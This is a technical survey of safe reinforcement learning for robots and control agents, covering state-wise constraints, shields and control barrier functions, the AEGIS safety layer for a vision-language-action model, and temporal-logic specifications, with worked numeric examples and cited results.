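Yu and colleagues observed both errors with a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle while staying within a band of altitudes. Their method learned to track the circle accurately without leaving the band. Two other methods used hand-designed formulas to judge which states were safe. One treated every state with vertical motion as unsafe, so the quadrotor only flew horizontally and tracked the circle poorly. The other misjudged which states were safe, and the quadrotor flew above the upper bound. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method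 explores the edge of the feasible set, which causes more violations early in training.

A learned set can also fail badly. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) retested RAC, an algorithm by Yu and colleagues, on two running and swimming tasks with speed limits. The table gives average reward / cost over five runs.

| Method | Constraint | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | State-wise | 2,754 / 0.0 | 45 / 0.5 |
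| RAC | State-wise | 5,014 / 391.7 | 75 / 14.5 |
| RESPO | State-wise | 2,323 / 8.4 | 37 / 8.4 |
| CAL | Average cost at most 25 | 2,631 / 28.3 | 31 / 27.9 |
| ALGD | Average cost at most 25 | 2,695 / 42.0 | 49 / 6.5 |

In two of its five HalfCheetah runs, RAC exceeded the speed limit at almost every step. Safe Score Matching earned slightly more reward than the two methods with an average budget and had almost no violations. Speed limits are a favourable case for hard constraints, because an agent that controls its speed well can run just below the limit and lose little reward.

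Safe Score Matching follows the same two-part rule, but its policy is a diffusion model, a type of network that can represent several options at once. This helps when an agent can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right but would hit it by taking the average of the two actions. Outside the feasible set, the method steers towards smaller violations but doesn't guarantee recovery.

Li and colleagues also prove that if the safety estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the method can mistake an unsafe state for a safe one only when the state's true value is between 0 and ε. For the car with an ε of 5 metres, these are states where it would overshoot by up to 5 metres. Requiring an estimated value of −5 or less removes these mistakes, but the car might then have to brake even when it could still stop almost 10 metres short, because the estimate can be 5 metres too pessimistic. Li and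 colleagues used no such margin in their experiments, and they say it is hard to know in general when a bound on the error holds.

The safety estimate can therefore reintroduce the trade-off between task and safety. Safe Score Matching judges whether a state is feasible by comparing a small number of possible actions. On a quadrotor task, raising this number from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations, but the quadrotor ended further from its target. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that training a policy together with its reward and safety estimates can be unstable, which is another source of error.

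### A multiplier for every state

Yu and colleagues still use Lagrange multipliers, but with a separate one, λ(s), for each state. In a feasible state, the multiplier can settle at a finite value. Outside the feasible set, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the multiplier rises to a preset maximum and reward has almost no influence. A neural network computes the multiplier from the state, since there are too many states to store one for each.

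Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe near hazards. A multiplier network can fix this, but it is prone to oscillation. As with a single multiplier, the penalty lags behind changes in the policy. The network also generalises, so raising the penalty near a hazard can also raise it in nearby safe states. Once the policy avoids the hazard, new data contain few examples of it, and further training can erase the penalty that kept the agent away.

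Their method makes two changes. Let F(s) be the total future cost expected from state s, minus a small tolerance. While training the policy, the method gives cost the weight

max{ 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) },

where ρ is a positive setting. If λ(s) is 1, ρ is 2 and F(s) rises to 0.5, the weight rises to 2 immediately, without waiting for the multiplier to catch up. The method then trains the multiplier network to output this new weight as its next λ(s). Earlier methods adjusted the network's parameters in the direction that raised the penalty on current violations, which could change the multipliers by the wrong amounts.

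Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each. It achieved the best overall combination of return and cost, and training was steadier than with an ordinary multiplier network. On the harder Button tasks, the other methods either broke the constraint badly or became too cautious. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, because the penalty spread further around each obstacle as the robot's speed and braking distance increased. The ordinary network rated almost everything as dangerous at high speed.

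They also prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that return is a concave function of the policy and future cost a convex one, which is not true in general. In the experiments, they relaxed the hard constraint to a tolerance of 0.1 to prevent overly conservative policies. With a tolerance of zero, F(s) could never be negative, so the update could raise a multiplier but never lower it.

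## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A trained policy can still choose unsafe actions, so some designers add a component that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Computer scientists call this component a shield, and control engineers call it a safety filter. It can run during training, afterwards, or both. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes between shields that remove unsafe options before the agent chooses and shields that override its choice.

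| Mechanism | What it must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shield computed from a model | The probabilities of all transitions that affect safety | A chosen probability of staying safe, including during training, if the model is right |
| Learned safety critic | Examples of unsafe events or a safety rating for each step | At best a statistical bound, because the critic can be wrong |
| Backup policy | What will probably follow an action, and a policy that reaches safety | No violations, if the predictions are right and the backup works |
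| Control barrier function | Where the danger is and how each action changes the distance to it | The robot stays in a safe set, if its measurements are right and it can act strongly enough |

### Shields computed from a model

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a computer can work out the risks in advance. Let ρ(s) be the lowest probability of ever entering an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states, and everywhere else

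ρ(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s′),

where the sum covers every state s′ that may follow action a. A simple shield blocks each action whose risk exceeds a threshold. However, small risks add up. An agent that takes a separate 1 percent risk a hundred times comes to harm with a probability of 63 percent.

*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) deals with this by adding a required safety level to the state. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities and a new required level for each possible next state. The shield allows the choice only if each new level is achievable and their average is at least the current level. In the crossing example, a required level of 90 percent lets the agent take the shortcut one time in seven, as does an average limit of 0.10.

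The SC2 paper proves that the agent meets the safety requirement throughout training and that the best shielded policy is also the best of all safe policies. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had proved both results for simpler rules that limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state. SC2 also handles nested rules. In its experiments, the agent needed at least a 50 or 90 percent chance of staying in states where its chance of never entering an unsafe state was at least 60 percent.

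The experiments covered four tasks, including a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states. The results are learning curves without an unshielded agent for comparison, so they don't show how much reward the agent loses by using the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the agent never gets "stuck", but this only means that it always has some allowed action, which could be waiting.

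Two other methods relax the need for a known model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) estimates the transition probabilities during training and computes the shield from those estimates. This requires deciding when to recompute the shield and how much exploration to allow. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned critic, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is.

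### Learned safety critics

A safety critic is a network that learns from experience how dangerous an action is. In an early version, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. The agent draws an action from its policy and executes it if the critic's estimate is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate),

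where χ is the permitted failure rate. Otherwise it draws again, and if none of 100 draws passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. An unsafe action can therefore still get through. If the agent has recently failed more often than χ allows, ε is negative and no probability can pass, so the agent always takes the least risky action it has drawn.

On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this method cut failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Stricter limits slowed learning of the task. Some failures occurred even with the limit χ set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

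A more recent critic, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), estimates the probability that every step of a manoeuvre will be safe. The agents learned to drive through a simulated city, where each manoeuvre consists of choosing a direction and continuing to the next intersection. If each of 20 steps is 99 percent safe, for example, the whole manoeuvre is only 82 percent safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each manoeuvre by the critic's estimate and rescales the results to add up to one.

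They compared this with a shield that checks only the next step. On a small map where the car repeated its previous action 30 percent of the time, both agents learned to reach the goal. The critic reduced violations by 75 percent relative to the one-step shield when it learned during training, and by 98 percent when it had learned beforehand. (Collecting the data for a pretrained critic may itself involve violations.)

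On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The long route, which earned a reward only at the end, is a more likely cause than the shield, since an unshielded agent choosing single steps also failed. The shield could still have encouraged inaction, because it always rated stopping as safe.

### Backup policies

Another kind of shield switches to a second policy when the first seems likely to cause a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli trained one policy to score points in Atari games and another to avoid violations. At each step, a learned model of the game simulated 512 possible continuations, and critics extended the forecast to 30 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli accepted a 10 percent risk, but to allow for sampling error, they let the first policy act only if at least 99 percent of the continuations looked safe.

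Violations in the shooting game Assault fell from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In the submarine game Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. Each agent was run only once, so the differences in score could be due to chance.

A backup policy gives a much stronger guarantee if the designer can simulate the robot exactly and knows a state in which the robot is safe. For a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles, that state can be standing still. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated robot stops without hitting anything, the shield accepts the action; otherwise, the backup policy acts. The robot always has a tested way to stop, because the shield checked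 one before accepting the previous action.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive when state x is safe and negative when it is not. It could be the distance to an obstacle, for instance. The shield finds the action u closest to the proposed action u_task that keeps h from falling too quickly:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Suppose h is the distance to the obstacle in metres and α is 10 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 5 centimetres away, and at up to 0.1 when it is 1 centimetre away. If the policy proposes 0.3, the shield allows that speed at 5 centimetres but reduces it to at most 0.1 at 1 centimetre. The permitted speed falls to zero as the distance does, so h never becomes negative.

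The calculation is fast, but it requires a formula for how actions change h. The guarantee fails if no available action satisfies the inequality, for example because the brakes are too weak.

### Safe but stuck

None of these guarantees ensures that the robot will finish its task. Suppose a robot's goal lies three squares ahead, the next square is a hazard, and a safe detour takes two extra moves. The robot was trained without a shield in a simulator where hazards did not slow it down, so its policy always selects the move straight ahead. The shield replaces this move with a stop. This leaves the robot in the same state, so the cycle repeats until time runs out, and both the violation rate and the success rate are zero.

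A control barrier function can cause the same problem. If the goal is directly behind a wide pillar and the policy's action is to drive straight ahead, the smallest safe change is to drive more slowly in the same direction. The robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there, because moving sideways would change the policy's action more.

Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies that did not account for a shield kept attempting unsafe actions, causing repeated overrides and back-and-forth motion. One remedy is to train with the shield in place. In the example, going straight ahead would then bring no reward, while stepping sideways would eventually lead to the goal, so the agent could learn the detour. The shield is still needed after training, because the policy may still propose unsafe actions where an override does not reduce its reward.

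### Permissiveness

A shield is more permissive when it leaves more safe actions available. Even a modest safety margin can make a task impossible. If a robot 60 centimetres wide must pass through a 1-metre gap, a shield that requires 25 centimetres of clearance on each side will block the only route.

The most permissive safe shield intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the feasible set, the states from which it can keep following the rule forever. Oh and colleagues prove that an optimal policy trained with this shield earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule. They conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent, but this is true only relative to other policies that satisfy the hard constraint. In the crossing example, even a perfect shield would leave the robot waiting. The theorem also assumes that training finds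 an optimal policy.

The experiments covered two approximate shields, with five runs each on a Circle task and a Goal task with four pillars. The agent whose shield simulates the backup policy had no violations during training. The agent with the other shield, which uses less computation and relies on a learned safety estimate, had some violations, but fewer than CPO or an unshielded agent. Both shielded agents matched or exceeded the final returns of CPO and the unshielded agent.

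On the Circle task, the agent with the simulating shield also learned faster and earned a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because pursuing high rewards leads the agent towards the walls, and the shield kept it on useful, safe paths. The advantage was smaller on the Goal task, where the shortest route often avoided the obstacles anyway.

### AEGIS: a shield for a robot model

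*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a control barrier function to an existing vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The system, AEGIS, first uses another model to identify the most dangerous obstacle in the image. It then locates the obstacle with depth cameras, encloses it and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, and corrects the robot's movements to keep the ellipsoids apart. The correction takes 0.36 milliseconds per step, and the vision-language-action model needs no retraining.

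They tested it on 16 simulated tasks with two obstacle placements each, totaling 1,600 episodes. In one setting the gripper could only move, and in the other it could also rotate.

| Setting | Collision-free episodes, without / with AEGIS | Task success, without / with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 18.7% / 77.9% | 50.9% / 68.1% |
| Movement and rotation | 17.1% / 68.9% | 57.8% / 67.5% |
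| Long tasks only, movement and rotation | 16.5% / 59.8% | 54.3% / 46.3% |

Average success rose because the robot knocked over fewer objects that would have got in its way. Success fell on the long tasks with rotation. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the arm may fail to recover from them.

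These success rates include episodes with collisions, so they do not show exactly how often the robot finished safely, but the figures do put bounds on it. In the movement-only setting, at least 46 percent of episodes with AEGIS were both successful and collision-free (77.9 + 68.1 − 100), compared with at most 18.7 percent without it. On the long tasks with rotation, the share was at least 6.1 percent with AEGIS and at most 16.5 percent without it, so it is unclear whether AEGIS helped there.

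The mathematical guarantee assumes that AEGIS identifies and measures the obstacle correctly, and it covers only the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, and some to other parts of the arm hitting obstacles.

### Guarantees that include finishing

A shield can enforce progress if the designer gives it a deadline. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a barrier function that measures spare time instead of distance:

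b = τ − (distance to target + v τ) / (u − w).

Here τ is the time left, v the target's top speed, u the robot's top speed and w the strongest disturbance. Suppose the target is a charger 20 metres away that can move up to 0.2 metres per step, and the robot can cover at least 1 metre per step despite disturbances. With 60 steps left, the robot has 60 − (20 + 12) = 28 steps to spare. It can pursue reward for now, but as b approaches zero, the shield steers it towards the charger.

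In the first test, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56 percent of cases during training. The second test added timed 10-step visits to each of two randomly moving targets, and the robot met the full requirement 95.2 percent of the time. Most failures were late arrivals, and Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay. In both tests the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained agent because it had to leave the rewarding area to make its visits.

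The method assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, that disturbances and target speeds have known limits, and that the robot can meet the schedule from its starting point. It guarantees only that the robot will make the scheduled visits, so the robot may still fail at the task that earns the reward.

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate) starts instead from a base policy that already completes the task reliably. It limits how far a new policy may depart from the base policy, so it is not strictly a shield. In every state, the new policy may make an action at most α times as likely as the base policy does. In an episode of T steps, if the base policy fails with probability at most p, the new one fails with probability at most p α^T. The method requires many test episodes with the base policy but no model of the environment.

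In the experiment, a robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without touching a hazard, so running out of time counted as a failure. About 10,000 episodes gave p = 0.009. With α = 1.12, the guarantee capped the failure rate at about 10 percent, and successful episodes became only 2.1 percent shorter. Above α = 1.25, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The policies were much safer than the bound guaranteed. At α = 100, a policy trained under the restriction reached the goal 14.3 percent sooner than the base policy, and 1,000 test episodes still indicated a failure rate below about 2.5 percent.

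## Writing the task and the safety rule in temporal logic

A cost limit restricts harm but does not require an agent to finish its task. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of events, can express both the safety rule and the task in one formula. Computer scientists first used it to check programs. Each of the agent's runs either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so a designer can define the success rate as the share of runs that do. Small differences in the formula determine whether waiting counts as success.

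### Always, eventually and until

The designer first chooses some basic facts that are true or false in each state, such as "hazard" (the robot is inside a hazard) and "goal" (the robot is at its goal). LTL combines these facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and operators for time. Katoen (2019), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, defines the operators over infinite sequences of states:

- Always A, written G A: A is true at every step.
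- Eventually A, written F A: A is true at some step.
- A until B, written A U B: B is true at some step, and A is true at every step before it.

If an episode ends, its last state can repeat forever. The table applies some formulas to a robot that starts outside the hazards and away from the goal and never moves.

| Formula | Requirement | Does standing still satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬hazard | Never enter a hazard | Yes |
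| F goal | Reach the goal at some point | No |
| ¬hazard U goal | Reach the goal, and avoid hazards until then | No |
| ¬hazard W goal | Avoid hazards until reaching the goal, or forever | Yes |
| G (low battery → F charger) | Whenever the battery is low, reach the charger later | Only if the battery never runs low |

The W in the fourth row is "weak until". Katoen defines A W B as "A until B, or always A", so unlike the ordinary (strong) "until", U, it doesn't require B to ever happen. If a designer writes W instead of U, a robot that never sets out still satisfies the formula.

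The formula ¬hazard U goal places no restriction on the robot after it reaches the goal. If the robot must avoid hazards on the way back too, the designer needs G ¬hazard ∧ F goal.

### Safety and liveness properties

A property is a set of infinite sequences, namely those that meet some requirement. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave formal definitions of two kinds:

- P is a safety property if every sequence that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
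- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that satisfies P.

"Always avoid the hazard" is a safety property, because entering the hazard violates it permanently. "Eventually reach the goal" is a liveness property, because a robot that has waited for a million steps could still reach the goal later. It is a liveness property even though a wrecked robot will never reach its goal, because the definition allows any continuation that one could write down, including physically impossible ones.

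Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the conjunction of a safety property S and a liveness property L. S contains every sequence whose finite beginnings can each be extended to a sequence in P, so it contains all of P. L contains every sequence except those in S but not in P. The sequences in both S and L are therefore exactly those in P.

It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If some continuation of a finite sequence satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

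The formula ¬hazard U goal combines a safety part, ¬hazard W goal, with a liveness part, F goal. An agent that stands still satisfies the safety part but violates the liveness part. Strong "until" (U) differs from weak "until" (W) only by adding the liveness part.

Adding a deadline makes reaching the goal a safety property. For example, if a robot must reach the goal within 200 steps and has not done so by then, no continuation can satisfy the requirement. The robot has violated a safety property in the formal sense, even if it has harmed nobody. The same applies to most benchmark tasks, because their episodes have a time limit. A violation rate should therefore count only breaches of the rule against harm, as it does elsewhere in this reference.

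### From a formula to an automaton

An agent cannot wait for an infinite sequence to end before it learns whether it has succeeded, so software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that updates after each step of the run. The automaton for ¬hazard U goal has three states. The table shows which state comes next, depending on what is true of the robot.

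| Current automaton state | At the goal | In a hazard, not at the goal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way (progress) | Done | Failed | Under way |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed (dead) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A run satisfies the formula if it reaches Done. Failed is a dead state, meaning no path leads from it to an accepting state. Under way is a progress state, from which success is still possible. A robot that stands still stays in Under way forever, so it never succeeds. For weak "until", the table is the same except that Under way is also an accepting state.

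Longer tasks need more progress states. If a robot must fetch a key before it opens a door, the automaton needs separate states for "no key yet" and "has the key". The robot may have to act differently in the same corridor depending on whether it has the key.

The usual way to provide this memory is to pair each state of the environment with a state of the automaton, which gives a product Markov decision process. With 100 positions and three automaton states, there are 300 pairs. The robot moves with the same probabilities, and the automaton follows its table. The probability of satisfying ¬hazard U goal is now the probability of reaching any pair that contains Done, so algorithms for reaching a target can be used. A deadline also needs a step counter, which can multiply the number of pairs.

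Some tasks never end. *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula that requires an agent to keep visiting red, yellow and green regions while always avoiding a blue one. The formula's automaton is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often.

For some formulas, the automaton's next state also depends on a guess by the agent. For "eventually the pole stays upright forever", the agent can declare at any time that the final upright period has begun, and the automaton enters a dead state if the pole falls after that. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) treats these declarations as extra actions. It uses this type of automaton because it can be much smaller than the alternatives, which made learning faster.

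The automaton also distinguishes breaking the safety rule from failing to make progress on the task. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), the algorithm ACQL takes its safety constraints from the transitions into dead states and its subgoals from the remaining transitions.

### Why maximising success permits a gamble

When the task and the safety rule are in one formula, the natural objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying it, which Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) call the satisfaction probability in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. A policy that only waits scores zero on this objective, so the best policy will attempt any task it has some chance of completing.

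In the crossing example, the formula is "no collision until the robot arrives", with arrival required before the deadline. Waiting satisfies it with probability 0, the detour with probability 0.50 and the shortcut with probability 0.60. Maximizing this probability therefore selects the shortcut, which collides in 40 percent of episodes. Collisions and timeouts count equally as failures, so the shortcut's 45 fewer timeouts per hundred episodes outweigh its 35 extra collisions.

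The formula doesn't change the choice of route here, because a collision already ended the episode before the robot could earn its reward. In a task like PointGoal1, the formula does give the robot a reason to go around hazards. But once the robot enters one, the run has failed, and the objective gives it no reason to avoid further harm.

Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021), in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*, warn that combining the task and the safety rule in a single formula can greatly reduce the probability of staying safe. Their algorithm instead maximises the probability of safety first, then the probability of completing the task among the safest policies, and finally the reward.

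In the crossing example, this ranking means the robot never crosses, because waiting is the only policy with no risk of collision. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) leads to the same result because it maximises the probability of satisfying the combined formula but requires the robot to stay safe throughout learning and execution. A strict ranking works well when a task has a completely safe solution, but it allows no increase in risk, however small, for any gain in success.

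### Putting a limit on the gamble

A designer can maximize the probability of success and set a separate limit on the probability of a violation. In the crossing example, limiting the probability of a collision to 10 percent gives the 51.4 percent success rate found earlier.

The roles can also be reversed. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, minimise a cost, such as fuel, while requiring a minimum probability of satisfying the formula. If the cost is collisions and the robot must succeed at least half the time, the best policy is always to take the detour. If the minimum rises to 55 percent, the best policy takes each route half the time and has collisions in 22.5 percent of episodes. This version explicitly rules out waiting, but no policy can meet a minimum above 60 percent, so the designer has to change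 any requirement set higher than that.

The table compares the objectives on the crossing example.

| Objective | Best policy | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the probability of the combined formula | Always shortcut | 60% | 40% |
| Maximise safety first, then success | Always wait | 0% | 0% |
| Maximise success, with collisions at most 10% | Detour 6/7, shortcut 1/7 | 51.4% | 10% |
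| Minimise collisions, with success at least 50% | Always detour | 50% | 5% |

In *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?*, Xuan and Wang study the case where both the objective and the constraint are formulas that a finite run is enough to satisfy. They show that the best policy may need both memory and randomness. Their example is abstract, but it could describe a robot that should deliver goods in as many runs as possible and must pass an inspection in at least 90 percent of runs.

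Half of the runs start where the robot can keep attempting inspection, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. The best policy there is to try until it passes and then deliver, which achieves both aims. The other runs start at a junction where the robot can either deliver or pass inspection, but not both. It should deliver with probability 0.2 and go to inspection with probability 0.8. Overall, it delivers in 60 percent of runs (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) and passes inspection in exactly 90 percent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8).

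A policy without memory cannot base its actions on whether the robot has already passed inspection. In the first half of runs, the robot must therefore either risk delivering too early or never deliver. Xuan and Wang solve this by pairing each state of the environment with the states of two automata, one for each formula. If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program then finds the best policy.

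### Turning violations into costs

The automaton can also supply costs to the constrained algorithms from earlier sections. If it assigns a cost of 1 when a run first enters the dead state and 0 at every other step, the expected total cost equals the probability of a violation, so the cost limit is a limit on that probability.

In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) assign a cost to each automaton state and also show the agent the automaton's current state. On twelve Safety Gym tasks, they compared this with ordinary PPO that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. The extra information raised return and reduced violations on four tasks, and on the other eight it improved one measure and worsened the other. On PointGoal1, for example, violations fell from 93 to 43 percent of unconstrained PPO's level, while return fell from 92 to 75 percent.

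In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a separate automaton for each rule and assign larger costs to more serious violations. Requirements to reach a goal also add cost until the agent meets them. Their method, PPO-LTL, adjusts a Lagrange multiplier for each rule. They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA with three runs per method.

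| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.262 | 0.013 |
| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.02 | 0.143 | 0.077 |
| PPO-LTL, cost limit 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.236 |
| Costs for collisions only, loose limit | 0.193 | 0.269 |

The stricter limit reduced collisions slightly but also cut the completed share of the route by two thirds. At that limit, PPO-LTL made about as much progress as a competing method whose car had almost stopped moving and completed 0.083 of the route. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the temporal rules are essential for balanced driving. The last row makes this doubtful, since a version without temporal rules completed about as much of the route. However, that version's result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.297. All the cars drove poorly after only 100,000 training steps.

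### Maximising reward among the most successful policies

Shah and colleagues use the formula to define the task and a separate reward to choose the best way of doing it. For example, the formula might list the places a robot must visit and the obstacles it must avoid, while the reward favours low energy use. They look for the policy with the highest reward among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

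They do this by maximising R + λV, where R is the expected reward and V is a score that approximates the probability of satisfying the formula. They prove that the result is correct if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)).

Here R_max and R_min bound the reward, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the gap in V between the best policies and the next best. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, λ must exceed 2,000.

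The gap exists if there are finitely many policies to choose from. An agent that can randomise may have policies arbitrarily close to the best, in which case there is no gap. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often unknown and recommend tuning λ by hand. In practice, this brings back the fixed weight that constrained reinforcement learning was meant to replace.

The method also does not prevent the gamble in the crossing example. The shortcut has a higher probability of satisfying the formula than any alternative, so the robot must take it whatever the reward. A designer who wants fewer collisions still has to set a separate limit on them.

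Combining a reward with an "eventually" formula creates another problem, which Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate with two states. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step in one state and nothing in the other, which it must visit infinitely often. No policy is best, because the agent could always earn more by making the visits rarer while still satisfying the formula. A deadline for each visit would prevent this.

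### Graded scores in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to measured quantities, such as distance and speed, and to time limits. It also defines a robustness score, which is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The size of the score measures the margin, so a robot that stops just short of its goal can score higher than one that never leaves, while a true-or-false formula gives both the same result. In the standard definition, "always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts.

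Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people and must come within 1 metre of its goal in the first 60 seconds. The table gives the scores for four possible runs.

| Run | Closest to a person | Closest to the goal | Safety part | Goal part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes safely | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hits a person, then finishes | 0 m | 0.4 m | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
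| Stops 3 metres short | 0.8 m | 3 m | 0.3 | −2 | −2 |
| Never moves | 2 m | 10 m | 1.5 | −9 | −9 |

The scores reward partial progress, which can help an agent learn. However, hitting a person scores better than stopping harmlessly 3 metres short of the goal, because the score compares margins in metres and the robot can miss the goal by much more than it can violate the required clearance. The designer can rescale the two parts, but that again means deciding how much harm is worth how much progress.

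Averaging the scores can also favor a riskier policy. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a score of 0.3, while another scores 1.0 in 90 percent of runs and −0.1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 0.89, but violates the formula in one run out of ten. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem for a related scoring method. It proves that a higher expected score guarantees a higher lower bound on the probability of success, but the bound can be loose.

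### Sparse rewards

An agent trained on a true-or-false formula may receive no reward until it completes the whole task. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the agent also earned an ordinary reward for visiting purple regions. Trained on the combined objective, it went to the nearby purple regions and ignored the formula.

The remedy, CyclER, rewards each step that the automaton takes around a loop through an accepting state. The agent earns a reward for reaching the red region, then yellow, then green. Each step counts only once per loop, so the agent can't collect rewards forever by repeating part of the task. CyclER chooses the loop from the agent's experience because some loops are physically impossible, such as one that requires being in the yellow and green regions at once. With these intermediate rewards, the agent learned to satisfy the formula.

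Costs can be sparse too. Quint and colleagues note that when only actual violations incur a cost, designers tend to use large penalties, which can make the agent too conservative early in training. They add a cost when the agent moves towards a violation and subtract it when the agent backs away. This raised the return at a given cost only when the penalty on cost was small.

### Discounting and long-run goals

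Discounting reduces the value of reaching the goal after k steps from 1 to γ^k, which can change which policy is best. Suppose a fast route reaches the goal in 20 steps with probability 0.60 and a slow one in 100 steps with probability 0.95. With γ = 0.99, the fast route is worth 0.49 and the slow one 0.35, so the agent takes the fast route even though it fails much more often. With γ = 0.999, the values are 0.59 and 0.86, and the agent takes the slow route.

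*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, some choice of rewards and discount factor makes the policy with the highest discounted return also the most likely to satisfy the formula. The right choice depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that no single translation into discounted rewards works for every environment.

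Shah and colleagues avoid much of the distortion by discounting by the number of visits to accepting states, not the time between them. Reaching the goal at step 100 is then worth as much as reaching it at step 20. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a similar option. Neither method rewards the agent for finishing sooner, so a designer who cares about speed still needs to set a deadline.

### What an agent can be sure of learning

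Yang and colleagues ask when a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of trials that does not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. They prove that this is possible only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. Without a time limit, neither the liveness property "eventually reach the goal" nor the safety property "never enter the hazard" meets this condition.

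Their explanation uses an agent with two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability p at each step, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. If it always picks the right action, it will eventually reach the goal with probability 1, but it doesn't know which action that is. With p equal to one in a million, 10,000 trials have only about a 1 percent chance of revealing any difference between the actions. Without that evidence, the agent can only guess, and half the time it will end up in the trap. However many trials the designer allows, p could be so small that they would probably reveal no difference.

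A deadline removes the problem and makes the guarantee possible. If the agent has only 1,000 steps, even the right action reaches the goal with a probability of at most 0.1 percent, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. However, a policy that meets the guarantee may still be useless for the task.

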